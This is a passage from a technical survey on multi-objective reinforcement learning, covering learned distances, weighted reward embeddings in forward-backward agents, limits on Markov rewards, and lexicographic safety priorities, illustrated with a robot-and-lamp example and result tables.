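Bao and colleagues try to correct for lucky transitions, which can make a subgoal look better than it is. During training, their method gives less weight to a subgoal when the learned distance suggests that reaching it requires a detour. Most of their improvement on OGBench came from the more flexible subgoal distribution rather than from this weighting. Penalising detours may be counterproductive for a user who wants to avoid the lamp, because under a step-based distance every point found only on route 2 counts as a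 detour.

### Distance from a hazard

A learned distance can also measure how close the agent is to danger. The user could require a robot to stay at least m steps from a hazard h, so that d(s, h) ≥ m for every state s in the run. The distance should be measured from the robot to the hazard. A robot at the top of a staircase may be one step from the bottom even if it could never climb back up, so measuring from the bottom to the robot would make the hazard seem far away.

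This margin doesn't measure the probability of an accident. The distance d(s, h) is the lowest cost of reaching the hazard, as if the agent were trying to get there. A robot two steps from a staircase on a dry floor may have almost no chance of falling, while one five steps away on ice may have a 5% chance. A margin of three steps would forbid the safer position and allow the more dangerous one. Myers and colleagues' distance takes chance into account, but it assumes the policy that is best at reaching the hazard, so it doesn't give the risk under the policy the robot follows.

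*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns a value from the margins to the target and to forbidden states, combining them by taking maxima and minima along the route instead of adding up costs. This suits a user who cares about the worst moment of a run, but the value isn't an accident probability and can't be multiplied by k. *QuasiNav* (2024) uses a quasimetric for the direction-dependent costs of crossing outdoor terrain and adds safety as a separate constraint. Hard limits of this kind don't weigh accidents against path cost, so they don't express the trade-off in the lamp example.

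### A distance with an adjustable cost weight

The most direct solution is to make k an input to the distance. The agent would learn

d(s, g, k) = the minimum over policies of (expected steps + k × expected accidents).

The expected number of accidents adds up along a route, and it equals the probability of an accident when at most one can happen. For each fixed k, the costs are non-negative, so d is still a quasimetric. In the lamp example, with only routes 1 and 2 available, d is the smaller of 10 + 0.05k and 14. The agent would take route 1 for the cheap lamp and route 2 for the antique, without further training.

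In a deterministic environment, QRL's objective needs only a small change. Designers would draw a random k for each training example and replace the constraint on a transition with

d(s, s′, k) ≤ 1 + k × accidents on that transition.

The user could also use the learned distance to see both the cost and the risk of the agent's route before choosing k. When k increases slightly, the cost rises by the increase times the expected number of accidents, so the slope of the cost with respect to k is that expected number. In an idealised version of the lamp example that treats the 5% risk as a fixed cost, the slope is 0.05 below k = 80 and 0 above it.

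The agent has more to learn, because it needs the best route between every pair of states at every k. Errors matter most near k = 80, where a small mistake in the estimated distance can change the route. Real accidents also depend on chance, so the training method would need to estimate average costs instead of treating each recorded transition as repeatable. The data must show when accidents happen, and the designers must decide what counts as one. If they label falling lamps but not scratched floors, a user who cares about the floor can't protect it by changing k.

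## Weighted sums of objectives

A distance that takes k as an input lets a user trade steps against accidents, but its designers have to choose both quantities before training. Linear reward representations remove that requirement for any objective that a reward function can describe. After pretraining, the user writes a reward for each objective and takes their weighted sum. These agents handle weighted trade-offs better than any other request that goes beyond a single target.

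### Changing the weights after pretraining

An FB agent's reward embedding is z = E[r(s)B(s)]. For two objectives r₁ and r₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, this gives

z = E[ (w₁r₁(s) + w₂r₂(s)) B(s) ] = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂,

so the embedding of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the embeddings. In the lamp example, let r₁ be −1 in every state before the robot arrives, and let r₂ be −1 in the state where the lamp falls. The agent computes z₁ and z₂ once, and z₁ + kz₂ is then the embedding for any k. An owner who replaces a cheap lamp with an antique changes k from 20 to 1,000, and the agent doesn't need to train again or go back to the data. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write this for any number of objectives as z = Hλ, where λ is the list of weights and each column of H is the embedding of one objective.

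As k rises, the embedding moves along a straight line, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. If only routes 1 and 2 are available, an exact agent switches abruptly from one to the other at k = 80.

The user also has to add the embeddings before rescaling them. Implementations often rescale z to a fixed length, which doesn't change the best policy if z is already the finished sum. But suppose z₁ has length 50 and z₂ has length 0.5, because lamps seldom fall in the training data. Rescaling both to the same length before adding them multiplies the lamp's relative weight by 100, so a user who asks for k = 20 gets k = 2,000.

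### The convex coverage set

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Suppose the robot has four routes to the room:

| Route | Steps | Risk to the lamp | Cheapest when k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 12 | 1% | 50 to 200 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.8% | Never |
| 2 | 14 | 0% | 200 or more |

Routes 1, 2 and 3 form a convex coverage set. Route 4 isn't needed, although no other single route beats it on both steps and risk. At k = 200, for instance, its weighted sum is 14.6, compared with 14 for each of routes 2 and 3.

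Successor features make such a set easy to use. If the features are the objectives themselves, route 3's successor features are 12 steps and 0.01 accidents, ignoring discounting. The agent can then score each stored policy for a new k with one multiplication and one addition, and if the library is a convex coverage set, the best-scoring policy is optimal. SFOLS, one of the methods Chen and colleagues use for comparison, combines successor features with a procedure that builds the set by solving a sequence of single-objective problems.

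An exact FB agent doesn't store an explicit library of policies, but its policies π_z include a convex coverage set for any objectives the user might later specify.

### When one reward can capture a preference

Some users care about several objectives but don't give them fixed weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, can represent such preferences. Let J₁, …, J_k be a policy's expected returns on k objectives. A multi-objective preference is a rule that uses these returns to rank every policy in the environment. A reward R represents the preference if ranking policies by their expected return on R gives the same order.

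Their Theorem 1 states that if any Markov reward captures the preference, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k of the objectives' rewards does too. So if no weighted sum captures a preference, no Markov reward can.

The proof uses the occupancy measure, here counted over pairs of states and actions:

1. J₁, …, J_k and the return J on R are all linear functions of this measure.
2. The preference depends only on J₁, …, J_k. Two policies that agree on all of these must tie, so they must also have the same J.
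3. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve fill a solid region. Starting from a point inside it, we can make a small change in any direction that keeps J₁, …, J_k fixed, and J can't change either. Because the functions are linear, the same is true of large changes.
4. By linear algebra, a function that stays constant whenever J₁, …, J_k all do must be a weighted sum of them.

Skalse and Abate note that their result parallels a 1955 theorem about social choice by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members have utility functions over outcomes, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member expects the same utility from both. The group's utility must then be a linear combination of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, objectives replace people and whole runs replace outcomes. But Harsanyi's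 theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every possible lottery over them, whereas an environment can have infinitely many runs and policies can produce only some distributions over them. Harsanyi's result doesn't hold in general under these conditions, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

A reward embedding encodes one Markov reward, so the theorem applies to every linear reward representation, even an exact one. Skalse and Abate show as corollaries that, outside degenerate cases, no Markov reward can express strict priorities, a preference for the policy whose worst objective scores highest, or thresholds.

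### Ranking every policy or finding the best one

The limit almost disappears if the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, which is arguably enough because the agent will follow only one policy. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other action makes it the only optimal policy, as Skalse and Abate show in an appendix. But no Markov reward can, for example, make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever a random mixture of actions is optimal, so is each action in it.

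Skalse and Abate answer that training seldom finds the optimal policy in complex environments, such as those in robotics. Training then has to use the reward to choose among the imperfect policies it does find, and that choice is reliably correct only if the reward ranks them all as the user would.

Suppose a user wants to minimize the number of steps plus 10,000 times the square of the accident probability, so each extra percentage point of risk matters more than the last. The designers approximate this with a weighted sum, using k = 70.

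| Route | Steps | Risk | User's cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 35 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 1% | 13 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 0% | 14 | 14.0 |

Route 3 has the lowest cost under both measures. But if the agent never learned route 3, minimising the weighted sum leads it to take route 1, which this user considers by far the worst. With k = 100, the weighted sum would rank these three routes correctly but still misjudge other policies. For example, a robot that tosses a coin between routes 1 and 3 averages 11 steps and a 3% risk. Its weighted sum is then 14, the same as route 2's, but the user puts its cost at 20. By the theorem, every choice of k leads to some mistake of this kind.

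This answer is especially strong for pretrained agents, because they have to prepare for so many tasks that they are rarely optimal for any one of them. For example, Sikchi and colleagues used search to find better policies than those the embeddings had selected. The objection also depends on someone being able to write the reward. To give −1 for every wrong action, the user must already know the right action in each state, and so hardly needs the agent to find it.

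The theorem matters less to a user who can watch the robot and adjust the weights. If they see it take route 1, they can raise k above 80, and it will take route 2. They don't need a k that ranks every policy, as long as they can tolerate a few unsatisfactory runs while they look for a k that works.

### Wishes that the features leave out

Even when a preference is a perfect weighted sum of objectives, the agent can be unable to represent it exactly. An agent has a limited number of features, and it can exactly represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, a set called their span. For any other reward, the agent usually finds the closest match by least squares, choosing the z that minimises the average squared difference between φ(s)ᵀz and r(s). It ignores the remainder, called the projection error. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimistic Task Inference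 for Behavior Foundation Models* that a well-trained agent is guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span. FB has the same limit, because averaging r(s)B(s) solves the same least-squares problem for a rescaled version of its features.

A small example shows how a wish can vanish completely. Suppose a world has three states, s = −1, 0 and 1, which are equally common in the data, and the agent has two features, the constant 1 and the position s. It can represent only rewards of the form a + bs. A user who wants the robot in the middle gives a reward of 1 at s = 0 and 0 elsewhere. The total squared error is

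(a − b)² + (a − 1)² + (a + b)² = 3a² − 2a + 1 + 2b²,

which is smallest at a = 1/3 and b = 0. The fitted reward is 1/3 everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to go to the middle.

| Reward at −1, 0 and 1 | Fitted reward | State the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.17, 0.33, 0.83 | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | None |
| 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.42 | Right |

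In the last row, the user values the middle ten times as much as the right, but the agent goes right. Raising the weight on the middle to a million wouldn't help. Least squares is linear in the reward, so the fit to the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the fits, and the fit for the middle is flat at any weight. This linearity makes weights easy to change, but it also means that no choice of weights can restore an objective the features leave out. Adding a third feature, s², would solve the problem because the features could then represent the objective for the middle exactly, as 1 − s².

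Least squares can also lead the agent to the wrong state when the features are good enough to identify the best one. Suppose 60% of the data is from the left state, 39% from the middle and 1% from the right, with rewards of 0.3, 0 and 1. The fit mostly follows the two common states, so its slope is negative and it predicts rewards of 0.28, 0.06 and −0.16. The agent goes left, although the reward on the right is more than three times as large and any positive slope b would have led the agent there.

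### Improving the features and the fit

Adding more features can make the fit less reliable. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained agents with 25 to 1,000 features on a maze task and inferred each task from the same number of reward samples. With least squares, the success rate peaked at 74.3% for 50 features and fell to 9.2% for 500.

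Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, instead let some features depend on the task. Their agent computes the embedding in four or eight blocks. The first block is z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], as in ordinary FB. The second is z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)], so its features can depend on the first block, and each later block can use the ones before it in the same way. If the first block shows that the rewards are in the top-left corner of a room, later blocks can use features that distinguish positions in that corner. Cetin and colleagues prove that FB's optimality theorem still holds when training is exact, and that two blocks are enough to represent any mapping from rewards to embeddings.

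Success at reaching targets with a simulated robot arm rose by 15% in relative terms, and the overall effect was "positive but moderate". Changes that helped the agent learn from existing datasets often mattered more, and Cetin and colleagues conclude that expressivity probably wasn't the main limitation in the environments they tested. Because B₂ depends on z₁ in their design, the embedding of a weighted sum of rewards is no longer the weighted sum of their embeddings. A user who changes k has to combine the rewards first and compute a new embedding from the data, though the agent still needs no further training.

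The span can also shrink during pretraining. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learn features by predicting the next state's features from the current state's features and the action. This is simpler than learning features from occupancy measures, and it doesn't require estimates for actions that are missing from the data. But a network can make prediction easier by giving every state similar features, and Jajoo and colleagues found that the features of different states grew steadily more similar during training. In the three-state world, the extreme case would leave only the constant feature, and the agent couldn't tell left from right.

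They counteract this with a penalty that keeps the features uncorrelated and equally large on average. Even a weight of 0.01 on the penalty stopped the features from becoming more alike. The resulting agents did as well as or better than agents trained with more complex objectives. They also still worked with datasets that covered little of the environment, on which earlier methods did poorly. The penalty doesn't ensure that the features include the ones a particular user needs.

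Tu and colleagues leave the pretrained agent unchanged and improve the fit. They prove that the value lost by following the fitted reward is at most the largest error in that reward times the total difference between the occupancy measures of the resulting policy and the optimal one. An inaccurate reward therefore does no harm if it leads to the same behaviour. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares embedding and divides the sampled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group. It then adjusts z to raise the fitted rewards of the high-reward group above those of the low-reward group, while a penalty keeps the fit close to the original. In the example with the rare right state, this would push the slope towards the right. It can't help when the middle state is the goal, because no reward of the form a + bs is highest there.

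On nine navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench, BLS raised the average success rate across five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. With FB features, the rate rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, and the largest gain for any one kind was from 32.6% to 45.3%. Two search methods from Sikchi and colleagues reached 20.8% and 27.7%, even though they had 20 practice episodes per task and BLS had none. BLS also improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks whose rewards give feedback at every step, though usually by less. The BLS calculation takes about a second.

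Most of the evidence for BLS concerns success at a task, which is easier to preserve than a trade-off. Tu and colleagues aim to keep states in the right order of reward, and they acknowledge that this rule is empirical and not guaranteed. In the two-corridor example, a user who values room B at 0.8 and one who values it at 0.1 both rank A above B and B above the blockage, but the agent should take a different corridor for each. BLS also treats all states in the high-reward group alike when it separates the groups, so it could blur the difference between A and B if both are in it.

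### MORL-FB: training around the objectives

Designers who know the objectives before training, but not the weights, can concentrate the agent's practice on the trade-offs that users might request. Chen and colleagues do this with MORL-FB, named after multi-objective reinforcement learning. Ordinary FB practises with random embeddings, most of which have little to do with speed, energy use or whatever else the user will care about. MORL-FB chooses its embeddings as follows:

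1. It draws a random set of weights λ.
2. It draws a batch of past transitions, multiplies B(s) by the weighted reward for each one, and averages the results to get z.
3. It rescales z, follows π_z and adds the new experience to its data.
4. It trains F, B and the policy on embeddings produced in the same way.

If step 2 used all the data, every embedding would have the form Hλ. With two objectives, these embeddings would lie in a plane within a space of up to 300 dimensions, which would give the agent too little variety early in training. Step 2 uses small batches instead, which scatter the embeddings around the plane, so the agent also practises related tasks. Another training term, which Chen and colleagues call the auxiliary Q loss, fits F(s, a, z)ᵀz to the weighted rewards that the agent receives. MORL-FB uses the reward for each objective during training, so it isn't strictly a zero-shot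 agent.

Chen and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on six simulated robot tasks from the MO-Gymnasium benchmark. Each method had 3 million steps of practice and five training runs per task. The objectives include speed in one or two directions, jump height and low energy use. The scores below are weighted returns averaged over random weights.

| Robot (number of objectives) | Ordinary FB | Best other method | MORL-FB |
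|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (2) | 1,260 | 6,850 | 7,690 |
| Walker (2) | 290 | 1,920 | 1,870 |
| Hopper (3) | 10 | 1,820 | 2,360 |
| Ant (3) | 10 | 1,810 | 3,430 |
| Humanoid (2) | 244 | 451 | 813 |
| Humanoid (5) | 550 | 720 | 1,110 |

MORL-FB came first on five of the six tasks and a close second on the other. One competitor, PD-MORL, ran without a pretrained component that requires three to five times as much data. With that component, PD-MORL scored 3,590 on the ant task, slightly more than MORL-FB, but still trailed on the other five.

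Ordinary FB can in theory represent every weighted sum, but its low scores show that this doesn't ensure good performance on the ones that matter. On the ant, MORL-FB's score fell to 1,230 when the agent practised with random embeddings and to −1,010 without the auxiliary Q loss. Most of the improvement therefore depends on knowing the objectives in advance.

MORL-FB can learn from far fewer weight settings. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with only a few, in which either one objective had all the weight or all objectives had equal weight, and then tested the agents on the full range. MORL-FB scored 2,260 on the hopper and 3,110 on the ant, compared with 2,360 and 3,430 after training on all weights. Linearity may help, since the embeddings for single objectives determine the embedding for any mixture.

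They also trained the half-cheetah with a curved function of the objectives in place of the weighted sum. The score, still measured with weighted sums, was 6,330. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because they applied the curve to the rewards at each step, which produces another Markov reward. The user with the squared accident cost needs a curve applied to the expected total, which this method doesn't provide.

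In a final test, Chen and colleagues trained the hopper on forward speed and energy use, then added jump height to the reward without retraining. MORL-FB scored 1,770, about three-quarters of its score when trained on all three objectives, while ordinary FB scored 20. With vertical speed as a fourth objective, MORL-FB scored 1,590. These objectives were probably fairly easy to add, because a hopping robot varies its height and vertical speed whatever its task. An objective that depends on states the robot seldom visits would be a harder test.

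## Strict priorities among objectives

A weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between the objectives. In the lamp example, someone with a k of 1,000 would still accept a 0.1% risk to the lamp if it saved more than one step. Some users instead want the robot to keep the lamp as safe as possible, and to save steps only when this adds no risk. This is a lexicographic priority, named after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that start with the same letter.

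Let J₁, …, J_k again be a policy's expected returns, now ordered from the most important objective to the least. A user with lexicographic preferences prefers π to π′ if π has the higher return on the first objective where the two differ. In the lamp example, J₁ is minus the probability of an accident and J₂ is minus the number of steps. Of the four routes, only route 2 has no risk of an accident, so the robot takes it, although it is the slowest. If every route had a risk of 5%, the robot would take the fastest.

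### Why one reward can't express the order

Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward ranks policies lexicographically if at least two of the objectives are non-trivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A trivial objective gives every policy the same return. Two objectives are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and opposite if they rank them in reverse. In each case the lower objective never breaks a tie, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

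Suppose some reward R ranked policies by risk first and steps second. R would then never rank the riskier of two policies higher, so it would never strictly reverse the ranking given by a reward based only on risk. An earlier theorem shows that if two non-trivial rewards never rank a pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, they must rank all policies identically. R would therefore give the same score to any two policies with the same risk, even if one took more steps, which contradicts the assumption that R uses steps to break ties.

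Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic basis in the 1940s, gives a more intuitive explanation. Their continuity axiom requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Let p be a 10-step trip that leaves the lamp intact, q a 14-step trip that leaves it intact, and r a 10-step trip that breaks it. A user with k = 200 is indifferent between q and a gamble with a 2% chance of r. A user with a strict priority is never indifferent, because no finite number of saved steps makes up for any added risk. They prefer the gamble when its chance of r is zero and q when the chance is above zero. An expected return changes smoothly with the probability of an accident, so it can't reproduce this jump.

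In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy all the axioms except continuity still correspond to expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, which the user compares in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of decisions and adds an axiom called Safety First, by which any chance of a designated unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If past events also don't affect preferences about the future, two numbers are enough. One tracks the probability of staying safe, and the other adds up ordinary rewards, but only over runs that end safely.

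Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, in a finite environment with discounting, lexicographic problems are like ordinary ones in that at least one policy is optimal from every starting state and always takes the same action in the same state. Strict priorities are still difficult to express to an agent that uses a linear reward representation. The agent can store an embedding for each objective and score any policy on each one, but the policy it follows comes from a single z, which encodes a single reward.

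### A large enough weight

A user who only needs the best policy, and not a correct ranking of all of them, can get it from a weighted sum if the environment is finite. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. There is therefore a smallest gap δ between the best value of J₁ and the next-best value. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest values of J₂, and suppose the agent maximises W·J₁ + J₂. A policy that falls short on J₁ loses at least Wδ and gains at most B. If

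W > B/δ,

no such policy can win, and J₂ decides between those that tie on J₁. Randomised policies can't do better, because their returns are averages of the returns of deterministic ones.

In the lamp example, the lowest nonzero risk is 0.8% and the routes differ by at most 4 steps, so any k above 4/0.008 = 500 is enough. This bound is higher than necessary, since route 2 already has the lowest weighted total above k = 200. With a smallest gap of 0.001 and a range of 10, the bound rises to 10,000.

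The weighted sum still misorders other policies. Suppose a fifth route takes 20 steps and has no risk. A strict user prefers it to any policy that endangers the lamp, including one that takes route 3 on one run in 1,000 and route 2 on the others. That policy averages 13.998 steps with a 0.001% risk. With k = 500, its weighted sum is about 14.0, compared with 20 for the fifth route, so it wrongly ranks higher. Raising k corrects this case, but the same error recurs if the robot takes route 3 rarely enough.

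Operations researchers have long used large weights in linear programming, where the task is to optimise a linear function under linear constraints. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give an explicit weight for problems with integer data. To minimise c₁ᵀx, …, c_kᵀx in that order, subject to Ax ≥ b, one can give the objectives weights of Nᵏ⁻¹, …, N, 1. The solutions are exactly the lexicographic ones if

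N ≥ 3 · Δ(A) · maxⱼ ‖cⱼ‖₁,

where Δ(A) is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of A, and ‖cⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in cⱼ.

Unlike earlier bounds, this one doesn't depend on b. That matters for agents because occupancy measures are the solutions of a set of linear constraints in which the starting state appears only in b, so a single weight works wherever the robot starts. The weight still depends on the environment, because the constraints in A describe the dynamics, and it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Skalse and Abate likewise note that approximating a strict priority with weights requires knowing in advance what returns policies can achieve.

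Some applications provide this knowledge. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) prioritizes the amount of work completed over routing costs by multiplying the amount of work by a large constant, plus 1 to make the order strict. If work is counted in whole minutes, δ is 1, and the constant only has to exceed the range of the costs. Accident probabilities have no such unit, and those of two policies can differ by any amount, however small.

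### Precision in a pretrained agent

Dividing the weighted sum by W doesn't change the best policy. With W = 10,000, the agent maximises J₁ + J₂/10,000, and its embedding is z₁ + z₂/10,000. The entire range of J₂ adds at most 0.001 to a policy's score. If J₁ is around 1, a 1% error in estimating it is 0.01, which is ten times as much. Unless the errors are equal for all policies, they determine which policy the agent follows, and J₂ has almost no influence. The same errors are ten times the smallest gap in J₁, so the agent may get the more important objective wrong as well.

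A pretrained agent can therefore fail to give a user the best policy, even if that is all the user needs and a suitable reward exists. If the features can't represent r₁ exactly, the part they miss may be larger than all of r₂/10,000. Estimating z₁ from a random sample of states, as Li and colleagues do for their humanoid, also adds noise. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 1% to 0.01% takes 10,000 times as many states.

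A third objective makes this worse, because the weights become 100,000,000, 10,000 and 1. The single-precision numbers common in neural networks hold about seven decimal digits, so rounding can erase the lowest-priority objective.

Weights also cause trouble in conventional optimisers. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022) warns that very large weights may cause numerical instability and that the solver may ignore objectives with very small ones. The solver can also optimise the objectives one after another in order of priority. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) says that most of the literature focuses on these sequential and weighted approaches.

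*Informed deep hierarchical classification* (2024) states a theorem that every lexicographic problem has an equivalent weighted sum if each weight may be infinitesimal compared with the one before it. An ordinary vector z cannot contain infinitesimals, but an agent can get the same effect by keeping z₁ and z₂ separate and comparing their scores in order.

### Algorithms that compare objectives in order

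Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build this comparison into training. One of their algorithms learns a separate Q-function for each objective and chooses an action as follows:

1. It finds the highest Q₁ in the current state and keeps every action within a tolerance τ of it.
2. Among those actions, it finds the highest Q₂ and again keeps every action within τ.
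3. It continues through the remaining objectives and picks at random from the actions that are left.

In one version, the agent learns Q₂ assuming it will keep filtering by Q₁ in later states, so Q₂ excludes speed gains that would require taking risks later.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a lexicographic optimum in a finite environment if it tries every action in every state often enough and the tolerance τ is above zero but below the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions in any state. Nobody can generally know that difference in advance. For a larger τ, the eventual shortfall on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 1, because the agent can give up 0.01 at every step. A robot that accepts an extra 0.1% risk on each of 14 steps may accept about 1.4% extra risk over the whole route.

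A second family of algorithms adjusts weights during training. The agent improves J₂ but is penalized if J₁ falls below the level it has already reached, and the penalty grows whenever this happens. Training thus adjusts the weight in search of a large enough value, so the user doesn't have to calculate one.

In experiments, the agents had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. One environment was a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on 10% of steps. The agent that filtered by Q-values was the safest tested but obtained no reward. Two agents with adjusted weights were less safe and obtained the most reward. The Q-value agent did best by the stated priority, though few users would want an agent that never reaches its goal. In another environment, where a car had to cross a busy intersection, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random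 driver, but the agents still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. Someone who puts safety first might prefer that the car stay out of the intersection if it can't avoid collisions.

Many users care about an important objective only up to a point. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies priorities with thresholds, such as "arrive within 30 minutes", where every value that meets the threshold counts as equally good. A slack is instead measured from the best achievable value, as in "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route".

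Thresholded Q-learning, a common method, fails in a very small maze. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. It is rewarded only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, only the final move has a value that meets the threshold. Everywhere else the first priority counts as unmet, so the agent ignores the tiles and takes the shortest path across them. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it never has to go there.

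Slack leads to a similar contradiction. Suppose avoiding the tiles requires a detour of two extra steps. The detour lowers the discounted value of reaching the goal more than waiting one step does, so any slack that allows the detour also allows waiting. Waiting also avoids the tiles. After waiting, the agent faces the same choice again, so it may wait forever.

Another previously known failure occurs when the agent collects the more important reward along the way. Q-values cover only future rewards, so they don't show how much of the threshold the agent has already met.

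Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and restricts each update to directions that should also improve the objectives ranked above it. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy with a 90% success rate, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first. The method can solve problems on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but it is unreliable even in mazes this small.

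### Keeping the order with a frozen agent

These algorithms all know the objectives during training. A zero-shot agent's network is already fixed when the user arrives, but the user can still apply the same kind of filter to whole policies. With an FB agent, the procedure would be:

1. Compute the embeddings z₁ and z₂ of the two objectives.
2. Collect candidate embeddings, such as z₁, sums z₁ + wz₂ for a range of weights w, and vectors close to these.
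3. Score each candidate policy π_z on both objectives. The scores are F(s, a, z)ᵀz₁ and F(s, a, z)ᵀz₂, where s is the start state and a is the action that π_z takes there.
4. Discard every candidate whose first score is more than τ below the highest.
5. Follow the remaining candidate with the highest second score.

If the candidates in the lamp example include all four routes, the tolerance has the following effect.

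| Tolerance on risk | Routes kept | Route taken | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.9% | 2, 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 1% | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5% | All | 1 | 10 |

The filter can select only from the candidate policies, and no weighted sum of steps and risk selects route 4. An exact agent would therefore consider it only if another reward produced it, such as one for passing a point along that route.

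The procedure needs no large weight, which removes much of the precision problem. Suppose every estimate of J₁ is within e of the true value. A tolerance of 2e then ensures that the filter keeps the candidate that is best on J₁, and the selected policy is at most 4e worse than that candidate on J₁. With e = 0.01, the loss could reach 0.04, so the agent still can't guarantee J₁'s priority when policies differ on it by only 0.001. But it now compares J₂ on its own scale, where an error of 1% of the range is 0.1 out of 10, so the less important objective can affect the choice.

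If the user doesn't trust the agent's estimates, they can run the candidates in a simulator, though this takes many runs when accidents are rare. Routes 3 and 4 differ in risk by 0.2 percentage points, and reducing the standard error of the measured difference to 0.1 points takes about 18,000 runs of each.

Filtering individual actions, as the training algorithms do, could let the robot respond to chance events along the way, but with a frozen agent the second objective is hard to score. Suppose the robot can go through a left or a right door. Behind the left door are a risky route of 8 steps and a safe one of 16, and behind the right door is a safe route of 14. Both doors lead to a safe route, so both pass the filter. If the agent scores speed with F(s, a, z₂)ᵀz₂, the score is calculated as if the robot will ignore the lamp from then on. The left door is therefore scored as an 8-step trip,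 and the robot goes left. At the next choice the filter rules out the risky route, so the trip takes 16 steps instead of 14.

Scoring speed with F(s, a, z₁)ᵀz₂ assumes instead that the robot will optimize only the lamp objective from then on. With exact values and no tolerance, choosing actions this way never does worse on either objective than following π_z for z = z₁. But a policy that optimizes only the lamp objective may never reach the room, whichever door the robot takes first, and the speed scores then don't help it choose a door. Lexicographic Q-learning avoids both problems because it learns Q₂ for an agent that keeps filtering its actions. A frozen agent has no such estimate.

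### Strict priority or a very high weight

Users who say that safety comes first may not mean it literally. If route 2 were closed, every remaining route would carry some risk, and a robot that strictly prioritized the lamp's safety would stand still forever. The user could rank arrival above the lamp's safety, but the robot would then accept any danger to the lamp for a slightly better chance of arriving. A strict priority on safety also lets speed count only when two choices carry exactly the same risk, which is rare when outcomes are uncertain. The robot might therefore walk for an hour to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

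Most people would accept some risk at that point, so their k is finite. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk to save four steps has a k of at most 4 million. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the user can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

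The best argument for a strict order is that the user often doesn't know the environment. In the lamp example, a weight of 500 is enough. In a house where two routes differ in risk by only 0.01% and the safer one is 40 steps longer, the weight k would have to exceed 400,000 to have the same effect, whereas the strict order stays the same in both houses. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about users who want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest applying strict priorities to AI control, for instance to keep a system inside a sandbox.

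Strict priority also suits objectives that can be satisfied in more than one way. Li and colleagues' two-wrist reward produced five different postures that all satisfied the formula. A user who wanted no change to the wrists could add low energy use as a second objective to choose among these postures.

The difference between a strict priority and a k of 4 million may not matter much for a pretrained agent, because both demand more precision than the agent has. Filtering with a tolerance is a reasonable approximation to either. It is probably also close to what many people mean, that the robot should add no noticeable risk and otherwise be quick.

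A tolerance does have a cost in consistency. Suppose a user ignores differences in risk of up to 1 percentage point, and there are three routes:

| Route | Risk | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 14 |
| B | 1% | 12 |
| C | 2% | 10 |

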